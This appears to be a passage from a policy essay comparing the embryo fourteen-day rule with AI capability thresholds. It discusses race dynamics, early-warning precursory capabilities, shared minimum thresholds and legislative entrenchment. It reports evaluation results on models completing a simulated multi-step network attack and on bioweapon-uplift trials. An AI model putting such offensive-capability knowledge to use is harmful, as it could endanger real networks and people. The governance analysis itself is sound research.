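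Theorists disagree about whether a shared danger restrains the companies that face it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Each company would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so the loss appears on both sides of its calculation and cancels out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk does restrain companies. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. They compare two outcomes, one where both firms race and one where both show restraint. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both outcomes are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable when the risk is high.

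The disagreement is largely about whether a company that slows down can expect its rival to respond. I find Fudenberg and Koh's assumption more realistic over months and years, but it requires companies to see what their rivals are doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new abilities until a model's release, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm that stopped holding back could build a bigger lead before anyone noticed. Visibility therefore matters more in AI than in embryology, because regulators need it to impose penalties and rivals also need it to keep restraining themselves.

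The pressure also differs between companies. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind tended to make less safe choices. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race in which the danger threatened individual players instead of everyone. But if companies behave similarly, an AI limit has to hold for the company in last place, because its G is the highest.

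### Respect and prevention

The fourteen-day rule and AI thresholds also have different purposes. The rule let people show the embryo some respect without agreeing on how much it deserved, whereas the thresholds are meant to prevent what almost everyone would regard as disasters.

A limit meant to express respect can still serve its purpose after someone breaks it. If a laboratory kept one embryo until day sixteen, many people would think it had done something seriously wrong, but a court could punish the scientist and the rule would still protect other embryos. Punishing a company after its model had helped cause an epidemic would do much less good. A limit meant to prevent that kind of harm has to work the first time, so it has to rely more on checks before release than on fines afterwards.

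The exact position of the limit also matters more for AI. Warnock could admit that the committee might have chosen a slightly different number, because day thirteen would have expressed respect for the embryo about as well. A compute threshold set too high fails even if everyone obeys it, because a model just below it may be dangerous. Lawmakers can allow a margin for error by setting the threshold lower, but this restricts more harmless models and gives companies more reason to resist it.

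The dispute over the embryo rule is mainly about morality, while disputes over AI thresholds are mostly about facts, which better evidence could settle. AI companies therefore have a better argument than embryologists do for revising their limits in response to evidence. That argument does not justify letting the company that wants to release a model decide what the evidence means.

Symons's *Rethinking the 14 day rule* quotes Warnock as saying that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope. Even people who want to change the embryo limit usually propose another number. *Weekly reads* (2025), a stem-cell blog, quotes the *Nature* road map, which describes day twenty-eight as "a clear stopping point". *The 14 Day Embryo Rule* tentatively supports thirty-five days but would keep at least a temporary ban on anything longer. Scientists who have worked under a limit counted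 in days evidently see advantages in having one.

### One rule that lasted

The fourteen-day rule is a popular example partly because it survived, so it is weak evidence about why limits survive. Suppose lawmakers in 1984 wrote twenty countable limits and twenty vague ones, and five of each are still in force. Countable limits would then have survived no more often than vague ones, yet someone who studied one of the five surviving countable limits might easily conclude that it lasted because it was countable.

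A better test would collect many limits, including forgotten ones, and compare how long they lasted once somebody wanted to break them. Research on other precedents may not have done this either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) systematically reviews work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including arms control and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes only work that makes recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. Such a review can show which lessons people have drawn, but not how often nuclear limits of each kind held.

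The embryo case is better for disproving general claims than for establishing them. It disproves the claim that a limit on a valuable technology can't survive once people are able to cross it. Britain's legal fourteen-day limit has survived for ten years since that became possible, though the pressure on it has come mostly from scientists, not investors.

### A count that forces a test

Lawmakers could combine the two kinds of limit by using a count to decide when a company must run an evaluation. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this, counting both effective compute and months. If the law required such evaluations, outsiders with access to the records could easily check whether a company had tested its model on time, even if the result was hard to judge.

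A company can run every test on time and still avoid a decision if the results are ambiguous, since the count only reveals missed tests. The law could put the burden of proof on the company, but that would also impose safeguards on some harmless models.

### Early warnings

Another proposal is to watch for abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these precursory capabilities and arrange them in zones that lead up to a red line. A developer that found one in its own tests would report it immediately to a government AI safety institute, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model moved closer to the red line, and would share it with institutes in other countries that could keep it secure.

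*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) has a simpler version, a "yellow line" below the red one. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need stricter safety measures.

In the illustrative model, an early warning requires a company to act while G is still low. The company loses much less by reporting an ability than by holding back a finished product, so it has less reason to dispute the result.

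Early warnings work only if the abilities that serve as warnings appear before the dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways such warnings could fail. The dangerous ability might follow the warning ability so quickly that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or it might appear without the warning ability.

Recent hacking tests show how short the warning can be. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, but neither ever finished the attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in six of ten attempts. The rising number of steps gave a warning, but only about two months separated the last models that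 always failed from one that usually succeeded. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but finished the attack in only two of ten attempts, so models with the same average may differ in their ability to finish, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

People also have to agree on the list of warning abilities. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, wants standards bodies to write the list and companies to adopt it in their policies and treat the warning abilities as "penultimate redlines". He concedes that experts may not agree and that an international standard usually takes about three years. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start with the parts experts do agree on. This would be faster, but the companies would write the first version of their own limits.

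### Shared thresholds

Governments would find it easier to act together if every company had the same minimum threshold. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block a coordinated response.

Anterola and colleagues propose such minimums, which companies would be free to exceed. In cybersecurity, a model would need stricter safeguards once it could finish the 32-step attack within a fixed amount of computation and a preset number of attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met this threshold. In practice, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 high risk and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it.

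The proposal has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt doesn't count as a crossing. But with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 79 per cent chance in thirty. Counting one success as a crossing may be sensible when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but it gives whoever sets the number of attempts a large influence on the result.

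A more serious problem is that a minimum acceptable to every company tends to be a weak one. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues compared Anthropic's wording, twice the normal rate of progress for a year, with OpenAI's, five times the rate for several months. Taking "several" to mean three, they found that both add the same amount of progress:

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 extra months of progress

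OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 extra months of progress

They chose the fivefold rate as the shared minimum because reaching it takes a more capable model. A company could therefore progress at twice the normal rate for years without reaching the minimum. Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.5 on a combined index of benchmarks was 2.7 times the earlier rate, well below five. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in October would also fall short, at no more than 2.9 under any of its methods, although METR used a different baseline. The shared minimum would probably not have applied in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold.

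In biology, Anterola and colleagues could not set a minimum. The companies' wording is already similar, but there is no available test that covers the whole process of making and using a weapon, is still difficult for the best models, and has been checked by several companies. Anthropic's trials show how unreliable a numerical threshold would be. People who used Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Opus 4.5 the ratio rose to 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small and reported without margins of error, so chance could easily have put either model above 2.

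Anterola and colleagues describe their cybersecurity minimum as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". No regulator can currently penalise a company for ignoring a threshold that the company has not adopted.

### Limits that only a legislature can move

Parliament could give a shared threshold legal force and make it hard to rewrite. But legislatures have little experience limiting what AI models can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most prohibitions by governments outside the leading AI powers apply to uses of AI rather than capabilities. The capability prohibitions it counted came from only three jurisdictions: ten from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India.

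A limit that is hard to loosen may also be hard to correct. A former employee of a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that fixed red lines were "too rigid for a technology that's changing this fast". The European compute threshold supports this worry, since it hasn't changed even though the Commission can amend it without a new law. If legislators set a threshold too high, a dangerous model could stay below it for years while they debated a change.

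Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making a limit easier to tighten than to loosen, much as British ministers can widen the embryo law's definitions but not change the number of days. An AI law could let a regulator lower a compute threshold or add to a list of dangerous abilities, but require a vote of the legislature to raise the threshold or shorten the list. Companies could fairly object that the regulator's mistakes would then accumulate on the side of strictness, and that a threshold set too low might hold back useful models until legislators found time to vote.
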